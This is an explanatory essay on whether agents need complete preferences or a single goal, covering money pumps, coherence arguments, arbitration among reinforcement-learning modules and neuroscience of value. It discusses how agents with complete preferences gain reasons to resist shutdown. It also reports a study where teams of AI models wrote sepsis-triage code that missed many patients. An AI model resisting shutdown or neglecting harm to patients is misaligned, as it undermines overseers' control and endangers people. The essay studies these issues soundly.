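Completeness is the axiom that matters most for shared control. We can choose between two things without ranking them, so the axiom is not trivial, even though an agent always has to do something. Abel and colleagues give the examples of a walk on the beach and eating breakfast, which may have no common measure, and virtues such as happiness and justice.

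The philosopher Elliott Thornley uses small improvements to distinguish indifference from having no ranking. If you are indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to one will make you prefer it. If you can't choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg probably won't make you prefer the egg. Philosophers call this a preferential gap, and it means your preferences are incomplete.

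In 2019 John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, described a committee that has such gaps and still can't be exploited. Suppose the parcel robot waits between jobs in one of three places, and its delivery and charging routines can each block any move that would lower that routine's own score.

| Waiting place | Delivery routine's score | Charging routine's score |
|---|---|---|
| X, beside the post room | 3 | 1 |
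| Y, beside the charger | 1 | 3 |
| X−, along the corridor from the post room | 2 | 1 |

The robot will move from X− to X, because the delivery routine gains and the charging routine loses nothing, and it will never move back. It won't move from X to Y, because the delivery routine would drop from 3 to 1. It won't move from Y to X, because the charging routine would drop from 3 to 1. It won't move between X− and Y in either direction, because one of the routines would again lose.

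No series of moves that this robot accepts can return it to where it started, because each move raises one score without lowering the other, so the sum of the two scores always rises. Yet no utility function over the three places fits its behaviour. The robot won't exchange X for Y or Y for X, so X and Y would need the same utility. For the same reason, so would Y and X−. X and X− would then have the same utility, but the robot prefers X to X−.

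Wentworth showed that a committee of this kind, with enough members, can reproduce any preferences over a finite set of options as long as those preferences contain no cycles. So a committee can also be just a way of describing how an agent behaves, and the agent itself may have no separate parts.

Vetoes also don't settle every choice. If the robot is in the lobby, where both routines score 0, both will approve a move to X and a move to Y. The robot needs another rule to choose between X and Y, even if that rule is only a coin toss.

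### Whether the committee would agree on a ranking

The committee avoids losses, but it can miss gains. Suppose the robot is at X−, and the only way to X is through Y. The delivery routine vetoes the move to Y because Y is worse for it than X−. So the robot never reaches X, even though X would be better for the delivery routine and no worse for the charging routine.

Problems like this led Wentworth to change his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argue that the members of such a committee have a reason to sign a contract that completes their preferences. In their example of a shared pizza, Wentworth scores mushroom 2, pepperoni 3 and anchovy 1, while Lorell scores mushroom 1, pepperoni 2 and anchovy 3.

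In a simplified version, Wentworth and Lorell have a mushroom pizza on half of all days and can swap it for anchovy. On the other days they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. Wentworth vetoes the first swap and Lorell vetoes the second, so Wentworth's average score is 1.5 and Lorell's is 2. If they both promise not to use these vetoes, they will eat anchovy on half the days and pepperoni on the rest, which raises Wentworth's average to 2 and Lorell's to 2.5.

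The bargain depends on how often each swap comes up. If they had anchovy on three days out of four, Lorell would do worse by always giving it up. But Lorell could agree to give it up on a randomly chosen third of those days, and both would still gain. In general, Wentworth and Lorell choose the probabilities so that the amount of anchovy stays the same and pepperoni replaces some mushroom, which both like less.

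When both promises are in full force, the pair act like one person who prefers pepperoni to anchovy and anchovy to mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a committee with gaps like these will tend to keep making contracts until it acts as a single utility maximiser. They say their argument isn't fully rigorous. It assumes that the members agree about which offers are likely and that bargaining doesn't break down. In their basic model, the members look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. Even with a complete ranking of pizzas, the pair would also have to rank gambles consistently to meet the conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

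### Remembering what one has turned down

Thornley thinks the case for completeness fails at an earlier stage. People who write about AI safety had often cited "coherence theorems", which supposedly proved that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will sometimes choose a plan that is worse by its own standards than another available plan. Thornley checked the theorems they cited and found that none proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't concern losses, and a theorem that does concern inferior plans assumes completeness. A critic responded with a short proof that an agent nobody can money-pump must have transitive preferences. But the proof assumes that the agent can put a price on every swap, so it also assumes completeness.

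A money-pump argument might show that consistent choice requires a single scale of value, which the theorems don't show. Suppose an agent prefers X to X− but has no ranking between X and Y or between Y and X−. It might swap X for Y, then Y for X−, and end up with something worse than it had. Thornley suggests preventing this with a rule that the agent never chooses anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. After giving up X for Y, it will refuse X−. If it knows which offers are coming, the rule never requires it to act against its preferences, because keeping Y is always acceptable to it.

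Gustafsson accepts that the simple pump doesn't force anyone to lose, and offers a longer one that is meant to. Suppose you own the egg and have no ranking between it and the album, even if one of them costs you a dollar or two. A dealer makes you up to four offers in turn, stopping if you accept one. The first is to keep the egg and pay $1, the second is to keep it and pay $2, the third is to swap it for the album, and the fourth is to swap it for the album and pay $1. If you refuse all four, you keep the egg for free.

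At the fourth offer, you might go either way. The careful choice is therefore to accept the third, because refusing it might leave you with the album less $1 and can't get you anything you prefer to the album. At the second offer, you would then be choosing between the album and the egg less $2, and could again go either way. So refusing the first offer might leave you with the egg less $2 and can't get you anything you prefer to the egg less $1. If you are careful at every stage, you will accept the first offer and pay the dollar.

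Thornley's rule defeats this pump too. If you have refused to keep the egg for $1, you won't keep it for $2, and if you have refused the album for free, you won't pay $1 for it. So if you refuse the first offer, you will end up with either the egg or the album without having paid anything.

Gustafsson's argument assumes that only the options still open to you should affect what it is rational to choose. On this view, an album you have already turned down is like money you have already spent. Thornley instead asks whether advanced artificial agents will in fact have complete preferences. An agent can easily record what it has turned down, and has good reason to if the record protects it from losses. Even if Gustafsson is right about rationality, Thornley's argument is better for predicting what capable agents will be like.

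The rule also suggests why Wentworth and Lorell's committee missed gains in the pizza example, which is that it refused every swap between options it didn't rank. Someone with a preferential gap can be willing to take either option. A robot with such a gap could move from X− to Y on its way to X, because nothing in its preferences counts against the first move. The contract makes up for a defect in unanimous voting, which an agent with incomplete preferences doesn't have to use.

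Thornley has a practical reason for wanting agents with preferential gaps. An agent with complete preferences will usually care whether people shut it down earlier or later, so it has a reason to resist shutdown or seek it. Exact indifference would remove that reason, but any small advantage to either option would restore it. A preferential gap would be less sensitive to such advantages. If Wentworth and Lorell were right that agents tend to close their gaps, this safeguard might not last.

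### A utility function for any behaviour

Even an agent that satisfies every axiom may do nothing that most people would recognise as pursuing a goal. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah observes that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that lies on the floor and twitches perfectly maximises a function that gives a utility of 1 to its exact sequence of twitches and 0 to everything else.

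The trick depends on giving utilities to whole histories. The committee of routines had no utility function over its three waiting places, but it has one over histories, because we can count "staying at X after starting at X" and "moving to X from Y" as different outcomes. Even the prize-winner's three cents might not be a loss, since we can't say that someone has paid for nothing without knowing what they care about. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller wanted to visit Paris, so the airline hasn't exploited them.

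We can rule out the trick by restricting what counts as an outcome. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) considers an agent that values only the state of the world at some final time. For such an agent, ending up with the same plates and less money is a real loss. But this restriction is an assumption about what the agent wants, and it doesn't follow from the axioms.

Grace accepts Shah's point that coherence arguments don't make any behaviour impossible, but thinks they could still make some kinds more likely. The internal states that produce an agent's behaviour can conflict even when an observer can make sense of everything it does. Grace imagines two cars with a couple in each. One couple is happily chatting. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are standing still, but only the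 second couple has a disagreement to resolve.

Grace describes an assistant that buys someone a gym membership for $5 a week, pays $7 to add morning classes, then cuts the price to $6 by agreeing to evenings only. The assistant may have wanted exactly this series of deals, but if it wants a good membership and low costs, and weighs them differently each time, it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change. Its designers also have a reason to fix it, and more consistent rivals might replace it. Grace expects these pressures to produce an agent much like the original but less conflicted. For example, someone who will sometimes trade ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen will probably settle on a rate of about twelve, and is unlikely to develop an unrelated desire.

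It is unclear how strong this pressure is. Grace notes that hundreds of thousands of years haven't made people consistent. For example, people reliably break the independence axiom in a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Many prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second pair of options is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from each option.

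Grace's *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021) lists conditions for an agent to reform itself. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency and change its preferences, the likely losses must be large enough to matter to it, and it must respond by becoming more consistent. It might instead decide that losing the money was fine because each swap was worth paying for.

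Grace also expects more consistent agents to pursue their goals more forcefully, because they waste less effort. A company that rotates between three chief executives with different priorities will keep undoing its own work, as Alice and the werewolf did. But the executives could stop the waste without adopting a single measure of success. They could agree not to reverse one another's decisions for a year, or each could run a different division.

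## How built systems settle conflicts between their parts

Engineers who build an agent from several parts can settle conflicts at any of four stages, each with its own problems. Suppose the parcel robot has one routine for charging and another for delivery. Its designers could combine battery charge and deliveries into one reward before the robot learns anything. They could let each routine learn from its own reward, then add up the routines' scores for each action. They could give every goal a priority that rises and falls, and let the goals compete for the robot's attention. Or they could build an executive, a separate part that decides which routine to run.

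| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Several measures of success | One number that trains a single learner |
| Scores | Every routine's score for every act | The act with the highest total |
| Priorities | All the current goals, and how much each matters now | More attention for some goals than others, and an act that serves the strongest |
| Executive | The situation | The routine that takes control |

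### Merging needs into one reward

Animals have to keep several things near an ideal level, such as their temperature and their supplies of water and energy. A homeostatic reward gives a learner the same task by rewarding it for getting closer to those levels. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, used a version with four needs. If *d* is the gap between a need and its ideal level, the agent's total drive is

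D = √(*d*₁⁴ + *d*₂⁴ + *d*₃⁴ + *d*₄⁴)

and the reward for each step is the amount by which D falls. Suppose the parcel robot has only two needs, and its battery is 4 units short while its deliveries are 1 unit short. D is then √(256 + 1), or about 16.03. Charging by one unit would reduce D to √(81 + 1), or about 9.06, and earn a reward of about 7. Making the delivery would reduce D to 16 and earn only 0.03. The formula has therefore settled the conflict in favour of the battery, and the learner only has to find out which acts bring in the most reward.

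Combining all rewards into a single number loses information about where each one came from. *Modular Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning with Decision Values* (Tajmajer, 2017) gives the example of a cleaning robot that gets one reward for everything. The robot can't tell a penalty for hitting a wall from a penalty for running out of power, and its owner can't switch off one of its functions without retraining it.

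Merging the needs also gives the learner a bigger problem to solve. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) describes a rabbit that looks for food and avoids a wolf on a grid of 25 squares. A single learner has to deal with every combination of the rabbit's, food's and wolf's positions, which makes 25³ = 15,625 situations. Separate routines for finding food and avoiding the wolf each deal with only two positions, or 25² = 625 situations.

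### Adding up the scores

In 2003 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars proposed a method called Q-decomposition. Each part of the agent has its own reward and learns its own scores for the acts available in a given situation. It sends these scores to a central arbiter, which chooses the act with the highest total.

Compromise is possible when each routine sends its scores for all the acts, not just the name of its top-scoring act. For example, suppose the charging and delivery routines both give going to the socket outside room 109 a score of 0.8. That act wins with a total of 1.6, because each routine's top-scoring act gets 1 from that routine and 0 from the other.

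But a score includes the rewards that will follow an act, and these depend on what the robot does afterwards. If each routine calculates its scores as though it alone will control the robot from then on, the totals can be badly wrong. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) explains this with an agent that can achieve one of two goals or stay where it is. Suppose the parcel robot can do only one more job today. Delivering has a reward of 1 for the delivery routine, charging has a reward of 1 for the charging routine, and a delay of one step reduces the value of a reward by a tenth. Delivering and charging each have a total score of 1. But the delivery routine gives waiting a score of 0.9, on the assumption that the robot will deliver at the next step, and the charging routine also gives it 0.9, on the assumption that the robot will charge then. Waiting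 has the highest total, 1.8, so the robot waits. At the next step nothing has changed, so it waits again, and it never does either job.

Laroche and colleagues compare this to Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves because it can't choose between food and water. But breaking ties at random wouldn't help the robot, because waiting has the highest total. In another of their examples, an agent surrounded by three pieces of fruit keeps walking into a wall, since a step towards any one piece takes it further from the other two.

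Russell and Zimdars solved this by making each part learn from what the whole agent actually does next. The rule that gave the lift its score, called Sarsa, did this because V′ was the score of the act the robot took next. Under the common alternative, Q-learning, V′ is the score of whichever next act the part itself rates highest, and this causes the endless waiting.

With Sarsa, the robot eventually stops waiting. Suppose waiting starts with a score of 0.9 in both routines, and the learning rate is 0.5. The robot waits, earns nothing and waits again, so each routine's score for waiting becomes 0.9 + 0.5(0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9) = 0.855. Every further wait lowers each score by another 5%. After 12 waits, the total for waiting is below 1, and the robot does one of the jobs.

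Simpkins and Isbell report that agents whose parts learn in this way reach the best overall behaviour, provided the rewards are all on comparable scales. Laroche and colleagues add that this guarantee requires every part to have information about the whole situation. A charging routine that has data only on the battery and the dock can't predict when the delivery routine will outvote it. Designers who want the guarantee therefore have to give up some of the simplicity that made separate routines attractive.

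The parts could instead assume that the agent will act at random. This prevents deadlock, but it makes the agent too cautious, because random steps near a danger often end badly. In a game modelled on Pac-Man, Laroche and colleagues found that such an agent collected fruit poorly near the ghosts. An agent whose parts predicted the arbiter's choices scored well, even though each part had information about only some of the game and so success wasn't guaranteed.

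### One network against four

Dulberg and colleagues compared merging rewards with adding scores. Their agents lived on a grid and could see only the squares immediately around them. The grid had four resources, each concentrated in a different place and each meeting a different need. An agent's supply for each need started at 0.5, had an ideal level of 5 and fell by 0.004 at each step. Each agent had a single life of 30,000 steps, so it had to learn while its supplies were running down.

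One agent had a single neural network, rewarded for reducing the total drive D. The other had four smaller networks, each rewarded for meeting only one need, and chose the action with the highest total score across the four. The agents were about the same size, each with about 1.09 million adjustable numbers.

The single network did better when it spent longer making random moves at the start, which let it discover where things were. The four networks did as well as the best single networks, or better, with almost no random moves. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that when the agent pursued one need, it also explored for the others. When thirst controlled the agent, for example, the network for hunger would learn about places it would not have steered the agent to.

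From step 15,000 onward, the researchers held one need at 20, a level the agents had never experienced. Over 50 runs, the agents with four networks kept the other three needs steady, while those with a single network lost control of them and did not clearly recover.

A fuller study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), tested the design in various environments. Modular agents again explored without being made to, and they coped better when the environment changed. They also kept meeting their needs well as the number of conflicting needs increased.

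The result with the fixed need may be partly due to the formula for D. A need that is stuck 15 units above its ideal level adds 15⁴ = 50,625 under the square root. If another need's gap then falls from 1 to 0, D falls from √50,626 to 225, and the single network receives a reward of about 0.002. With all the other needs satisfied, the same improvement would have given it a reward of 1. The agent with four networks doesn't have this problem, because each network's reward doesn't depend on the other needs. A fairer comparison would use a single network rewarded for reducing the sum of the squared gaps, since a need that never changes would then have no effect on the reward.

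Even if the modular agent's advantage is entirely real, it does not come from having no arbiter, because the agent still adds up its scores at a single point and every act depends on the result. The agent also has a common scale, since the researchers measured all four needs in the same units and gave them the same ideal level. It has no reward for the agent as a whole. The experiment is therefore evidence for letting each part learn separately before comparing their scores, rather than merging the needs earlier.

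### The problem of units

The four needs were easy to add up because the same people had designed them all. Suppose instead that one company wrote the parcel robot's charging routine and another wrote its delivery routine. The charging routine scores the dock at 5 and the door of room 109 at 1, while the delivery routine scores the dock at 0 and the door at 3. The robot adds the scores and goes to the dock, which wins by 5 to 4. The second company then releases an update that doubles all of its routine's rewards, so the door scores 6 from that routine and wins by 7 to 5. The delivery routine would behave as before if it ran alone, but the robot now goes to the door instead of the dock.

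Simpkins and Isbell tested this with their rabbit. They multiplied the rewards for avoiding the wolf by 10, as if another programmer had written that routine. A rabbit that added its routines' scores then settled at a lower level of performance than with matching rewards.

Tajmajer puts the routines' scores in the same units by rescaling each routine's scores so that its worst act gets 0 and its best act gets 1. This makes the update harmless, but it also removes information about how far apart the scores were. The charging routine would give 1 to the dock and 0 to the door, the delivery routine would do the reverse, and the two acts would tie. A routine whose original scores barely differed would have as much influence as one whose scores differed widely because the battery was almost empty.

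Rescaled scores can also add up to a bad compromise. In Tajmajer's example, a robot vacuum cleaner is heading for a wall. One routine gives 0 to turning left, 0.6 to going straight and 1 to turning right, and the other gives them 1, 0.5 and 0. Going straight has the highest total, 1.1 against 1 for each turn, so the robot hits the wall. Either routine alone would have turned the robot away from the wall.

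Tajmajer has each routine learn a second number, which measures how much is at stake for it at the moment. This number is high when a large reward or penalty is close. Suppose that near the wall it is 0.9 for the routine that avoids collisions, which favours turning right, and 0.2 for the cleaning routine. Turning right then scores 0.9, going straight on scores 0.64 and turning left scores 0.2. Each routine's stakes are measured against its own average, so doubling its rewards still changes nothing. But a routine for playing cheerful music could therefore have stakes as high as one for avoiding people. Tajmajer lets the user set a fixed priority for each routine, so that a person decides how much music is worth.

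### Why no arbiter is ideal

In 2006 Bhat, Isbell and Mateas proved that this difficulty has no perfect solution. As Simpkins and Isbell summarise the result, we might reasonably want an arbiter to meet five conditions. It should work with any set of parts. It should choose an act that every part scores highest. Its choice between two acts shouldn't depend on whether some other act is available. Multiplying one part's scores by a constant shouldn't affect the choice. And no single part should always determine the choice. When there are three or more possible acts, no rule for turning the parts' scores into a choice can meet all five conditions.

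The proof treats the parts as voters and builds on a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, Arrow showed that, except in the simplest cases, no method of combining people's preferences can satisfy a similar list of conditions.

Two obvious rules show the conflict. Adding the routines' scores meets every condition except the one about multiplying a routine's scores. Multiplying the routines' scores together meets that condition. In the robot's case, the dock gets 5 × 0 = 0 and the door gets 1 × 3 = 3. Doubling the delivery routine's scores changes the 3 to a 6, so the robot still chooses the door. But this rule can fail when scores are negative. If both routines give −2 to one act and −1 to another, the products are 4 and 1, so the robot chooses the act that both routines score lower.

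The arbiter could use a majority vote instead of numbers. Suppose the robot has a third routine, which keeps it away from people, and the three routines rank the places it could go as follows.

| Routine | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Door | Dock | Lobby |
| Charging | Dock | Lobby | Door |
| Keeping clear | Lobby | Door | Dock |

The door beats the dock, the dock beats the lobby, and the lobby beats the door, each by two votes to one. Suppose another rule breaks the deadlock by choosing the door. If the dock then goes out of order, the robot will go to the lobby instead, because the lobby beats the door. The robot changes its destination because the dock is unavailable, even though it wasn't going to the dock.

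The theorem shows that designers must give something up, but they can choose what. Some measure every part's rewards in the same units and accept that changing the units would change the choice, which worked well for Dulberg and colleagues. Under strict priorities, one part decides whenever it has a preference, so the robot with three ordered rules has what the theorem calls a dictator, although its rule about people applies only when somebody is within a metre. The theorem covers only rules that always give the same answer to the same scores, so it doesn't rule out Ngo's random ballots. It therefore doesn't prove that an agent needs a common scale, let alone a fixed top-level goal.

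### Goals that compete for attention

A system that reasons about its goals may constantly create new ones, so its designers can't give each goal its own learner. Pei Wang's reasoning system NARS uses priorities instead. According to *The self-organization of goals*, which describes the design, people give NARS its original goals, and it derives others from these and its beliefs. If NARS controlled the parcel robot, it might start with the goal of delivering parcels, learn that a charged battery leads to deliveries, and derive the goal of having a charged battery.

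Before acting on a new goal, NARS uses it to adjust a desire-value, because acting immediately might spoil something more important. The desire-value measures how desirable a state of affairs is, given all the goals considered so far. NARS pursues only states with high enough desire-values, and when two goals conflict, it pursues the one with the higher value. Each goal also has a priority, which reflects its current influence, and NARS discards low-priority goals when it runs short of resources.

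So NARS has a common scale for its goals, but once it has derived a goal, it treats that goal independently and doesn't keep checking whether it still serves its original purpose. The robot might keep its battery full through a holiday when there are no parcels to deliver. *The self-organization of goals* calls this "goal alienation" and argues that no truly intelligent system could avoid it, because such a system never has enough memory or time to keep track of why it adopted every goal, and its beliefs about which means serve which ends may be wrong. On this view, people who listen to music for fun are pursuing something that once served another end.

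If this argument is correct, a general intelligence couldn't be a wrapper-mind for long. But the argument shows only that an agent with limited resources can't check all its goals all the time, and such an agent could still check the important ones now and then. For example, the robot could check every night whether charging had led to any deliveries that week, and lower the desire-value of a full battery if it hadn't. An agent that did this thoroughly enough might keep its derived goals roughly in line with a fixed goal.

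OpenCog, an AI project led by Ben Goertzel, also makes items in memory compete for processing. It gives each item an amount of importance, which works like an internal currency, and the most important items get the most processing. Systems of this kind can fail by giving a goal too low a priority and discarding it before detecting that it has become urgent.

### Putting an executive in charge

Bhat and colleagues preferred to drop the condition that no single part should always determine what the system does. They recommended a "benevolent dictator", a special part that chooses among the others, but didn't specify how it would choose. Simpkins and Isbell later built one called Arbi-Q. It uses reinforcement learning to choose one of the other parts in each situation, and the agent then takes the action that part ranks highest.

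Arbi-Q doesn't use the routines' scores, so differences in the scores' units don't affect its choices. When Simpkins and Isbell multiplied the rewards for avoiding the wolf by 10, the rabbit did as well as before. It had learned to run the wolf routine when the wolf was near and the food routine otherwise.

To train this executive, however, Simpkins and Isbell had to give it its own reward, which they call the agent's overall goal. The executive earned 1 when the rabbit found food, 0.5 for a step in which the rabbit survived without eating, and 0 when the wolf caught the rabbit. They measured performance with the same numbers, so the executive's final score is less impressive because it was trained on the measure used to test it. The finding that the change of units did not affect the executive still holds.

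This is the best case so far for needing something above the parts. The researchers wanted to combine routines by different programmers without adjusting them, and they could do so only by specifying the whole agent's purpose. They specified it as a reward, but as Turner argues, an agent trained on a reward need not have that reward as its goal. The trained executive contains scores for running each routine in each situation. It need not represent a long and prosperous life for the rabbit, and its designers could retrain it with different numbers.

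An executive that picks one routine at a time also misses compromises. It would never send the parcel robot to the socket outside room 109, because that socket is no routine's first choice. The executive may also need information about everything that matters to any of the routines. If the rabbit's executive takes the whole grid as input, it has 15,625 situations to learn about, as many as a single learner has, though in each it compares only two routines instead of four directions of movement.

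Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, gave an executive a larger role in his 2022 design for autonomous AI. His configurator prepares the agent's other modules for each task. It sets what the perception module looks for, adjusts the model that predicts the results of actions, and changes how much weight the agent puts on its various costs, which are numbers it tries to keep low. Some of these costs are built in, and the agent can't alter them by learning. LeCun's agent would therefore have a single arbiter and a common scale, but its priorities could still change from one task to the next. He left open how the configurator would learn to divide a complicated task into smaller goals, which is much of what a general intelligence would need it to do.

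### Learning which subprogram to run

Reinforcement learners can also choose among subprograms called options. An option is a routine, such as a robot going to the dock, that counts as a single long action and normally runs until it has finished. This stops the robot from dithering by reconsidering at every step. But continuing can be dangerous if someone walks out of the lift in front of the robot, so it needs some way to interrupt an option.

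Options don't necessarily make the choice itself easier. *Separation of Concerns in Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to collect pieces of fruit as quickly as possible on a grid of 100 squares. With ten pieces, there are 10²² possible arrangements of robot and fruit. If the designers write one option for reaching each piece, the part that chooses among the options still has to handle all 10²². If they instead give each piece its own learner, which ignores the other fruit, each learner has to handle only 10,000 situations. The robot then follows whichever learner has the highest score, which takes it to the nearest piece. This may not be the quickest route overall, but it is a reasonable one, and no part of the robot has to work out the whole problem.

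van Seijen and colleagues distinguish the performance objective, which describes what the designers want, from the learning objective, which trains each part. Collecting all the fruit quickly is what the designers want, but no learner in the robot receives a reward for it. The overall goal exists only in the designers' description of the task.

Language-model systems use learned components called routers to choose among their parts. In a mixture-of-experts model, the router is a small part of the network that sends each fragment of text to a few of the many subnetworks. Another kind of router chooses between whole models. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, a router in ChatGPT decided whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model should answer each request. Both kinds of router arbitrate between subsystems, not between goals. If someone asks for help with a tax form, for example,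 the goal is the same whichever model replies.

### Who looks after the whole job

Developers also divide work among several copies of a language model, each with its own assignment. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that such teams could behave less ethically than a single copy working alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why this happens and what would help.

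In one task, Claude models wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445. The program couldn't meet both goals, so whoever wrote it had to decide how far to sacrifice one for the other.

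In each team, a manager divided the program into eight pieces, and eight programmers wrote one piece each. With three of the five models tested, the teams' programs caught a much smaller share of the sepsis cases than programs written by a single copy of the model. The differences were 59, 36 and 35 percentage points. With the other two models, they were about 5 and 1 points.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried many changes to the teams. Having the programmers review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Neither did telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped somewhat with two models. The most dependable change was having the manager write a document setting out what safety required of the whole system and name one programmer as safety lead, with the authority to change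 any file.

The researchers then used another model to read the transcripts and record whether anyone had tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did all of these less often than a single copy. Across the models, a single copy's program caught about 24 percentage points more cases than a team's, but the difference shrank to 4 points after the researchers controlled for testing, noticing and fixing. The benefit of a safety lead shrank similarly, from 26 points to 6. This suggests that much of the harm came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. The benefit of the document shrank only from 15 points to 14, so the document probably worked by making the programmers more cautious about their own pieces.

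The explanation fitted less well in a second task, writing a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Teams scored 3 to 17 points lower than single copies, but testing, noticing and fixing consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. Naming a lead and writing the document was again the most reliable remedy, though for one model it closed only part of the gap.

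The original teams already had an arbiter, the manager, who decided who did what. Their members had no conflicting goals and knew about both the safety target and the cost limit. Naming a lead gave one of them the job of checking the finished program and the power to correct it. This is some evidence that a system made of capable parts benefits from having one part that oversees the whole. But the team members couldn't see one another's reasoning and shared only files and instructions, whereas the parts of a single agent may share much more, and may have learned together from the results of everything the agent did.

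## Whether brains compare everything on one scale

Engineers can choose where a system settles conflicts between its parts. The human brain is the only general intelligence we know of that arose without a designer, so each side cites it as evidence. The commenter tailcalled thought people had a fixed goal in homeostasis, Byrnes thinks a single signal scores all our thoughts, and Pope and Turner think our values are a collection of shards. Neuroscientists have tested the idea of a common scale by recording brain activity while animals and people choose between different kinds of things. They have also looked for a mechanism that settles conflicts between the brain's parts.

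### The case for a common scale

Suppose someone often has to choose among 20 kinds of thing, such as food, sleep and company. Without a common scale, they might need a separate rule for each pair, or 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 rules. A common scale would replace those rules with 20 values. If a favourite food starts to make them ill, they then change one value instead of 19 rules. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, calls reasoning of this kind the "How else?" argument.

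Some researchers think a single scale is necessary as well as efficient. As Spurrett reports, Shizgal and Conover watched rats trade sugar solution against rewarding electrical stimulation of the brain, and concluded that orderly choice requires a single dimension of utility. But an animal could also choose as if it were using a single scale without having one in its brain. Researchers had to look inside the brain to find out whether it actually uses such a scale.

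Padoa-Schioppa and Assad did this with monkeys that chose between two juices, in amounts that varied between trials. Suppose a monkey prefers one drop of grape juice to two drops of apple, prefers four drops of apple to one of grape, and chooses each about equally often when offered one drop of grape or three of apple. One drop of grape is then worth three of apple to that monkey, and we can express every offer in drops of apple. The researchers recorded from single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, to see whether the neurons' activity followed such a scale.

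*Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) describes three types of cell that researchers found in monkeys choosing between juices. The activity of the first type followed the value of one particular juice on offer. The activity of the second followed the value of whichever juice the monkey chose, and the third indicated only which juice it chose. These variables explained the cells' activity better than the alternatives the researchers tried, such as the total value of both offers. The activity did not depend on whether a juice appeared on the left or the right, or on which way the monkey had to move its eyes to get it.

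In a later study, the activity of cells that tracked the value of one juice didn't depend on which other juice was available. This matters for money pumps, because an agent can have circular preferences only if the value of an option changes with the alternatives. People with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex make circular choices among foods more often than other people do.

The scale also seems to cover more than juice. Male monkeys gave up some juice to look at pictures of females, and orbitofrontal activity varied with the rate at which they traded the two. Levy and Glimcher's 2012 review found that, in people, activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, rose with the value of money, including uncertain and delayed payments. According to Spurrett's summary of the review, studies using consumer goods, food, pain and social reputation had consistent results. *Incomparability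 and Incommensurability in Choice* describes another study, in which activity in part of the prefrontal cortex varied with the rate at which people traded money for looking at attractive faces.

If these studies are right, brains use a common scale, at least for choices between goods. The studies don't provide evidence for a fixed top-level goal. Wolfram Schultz's *Orbitofrontal cortex neurons* reports that as animals kept drinking blackcurrant and grape juice together, they gradually gave up less blackcurrant to get the same amount of grape. The exchange rate therefore isn't fixed, but someone who thinks our fixed goal is homeostasis could reply that an animal with that goal would also change its exchange rates as it satisfied its needs.

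### Whether the neurons represent value

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) accept that people may be able to work out values when they need to, but doubt that people normally choose this way. They also offer other explanations for the recordings.

One of their examples is an early study by Tremblay and Schultz, in which neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better, and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv think the neurons were registering a preference, which is the result of comparing values and so can't be one of the values compared. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai explain the same finding by range adaptation. A neuron can fire only so fast, so it has to use the same firing rates for small values in one setting and large ones in another. On their account, the activity still carries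 information about how much better one reward is than another, not just which is better.

Hayden and Niv also suggest that the neurons may only identify the options. With three juices, there are six orders from weakest to strongest response. One order matches the animal's preferences and another reverses them, so if the order were random, a third of the neurons would appear to respond to value. Recordings contain some neurons whose activity rises with value, some whose activity falls and many that show no relationship. This explanation is less convincing for the experiments with many amounts of juice, because a random order would rarely match so many offers.

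Better rewards also attract more attention and produce more vigorous movements, and either could explain why neural activity correlates with value. Hayden and Niv therefore propose a stricter test. If neurons represent value, their response to a new combination of two offers of 0.1 ml of juice should resemble their response to one offer of 0.2 ml. Their response to an option also shouldn't change when experimenters make an animal prefer that option simply by exposing the animal to it more often. Hayden and Niv knew of no study that had directly tested the prediction about combined offers.

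### Choosing without stored values

People can often choose without giving each option an overall value. Someone looking for a flat can compare the rents, pick the cheaper flat if the difference is large enough, and otherwise compare the sizes. Hayden and Niv point out that one such rule, the priority heuristic, reproduces many of the oddities in human choice, including the Allais paradox.

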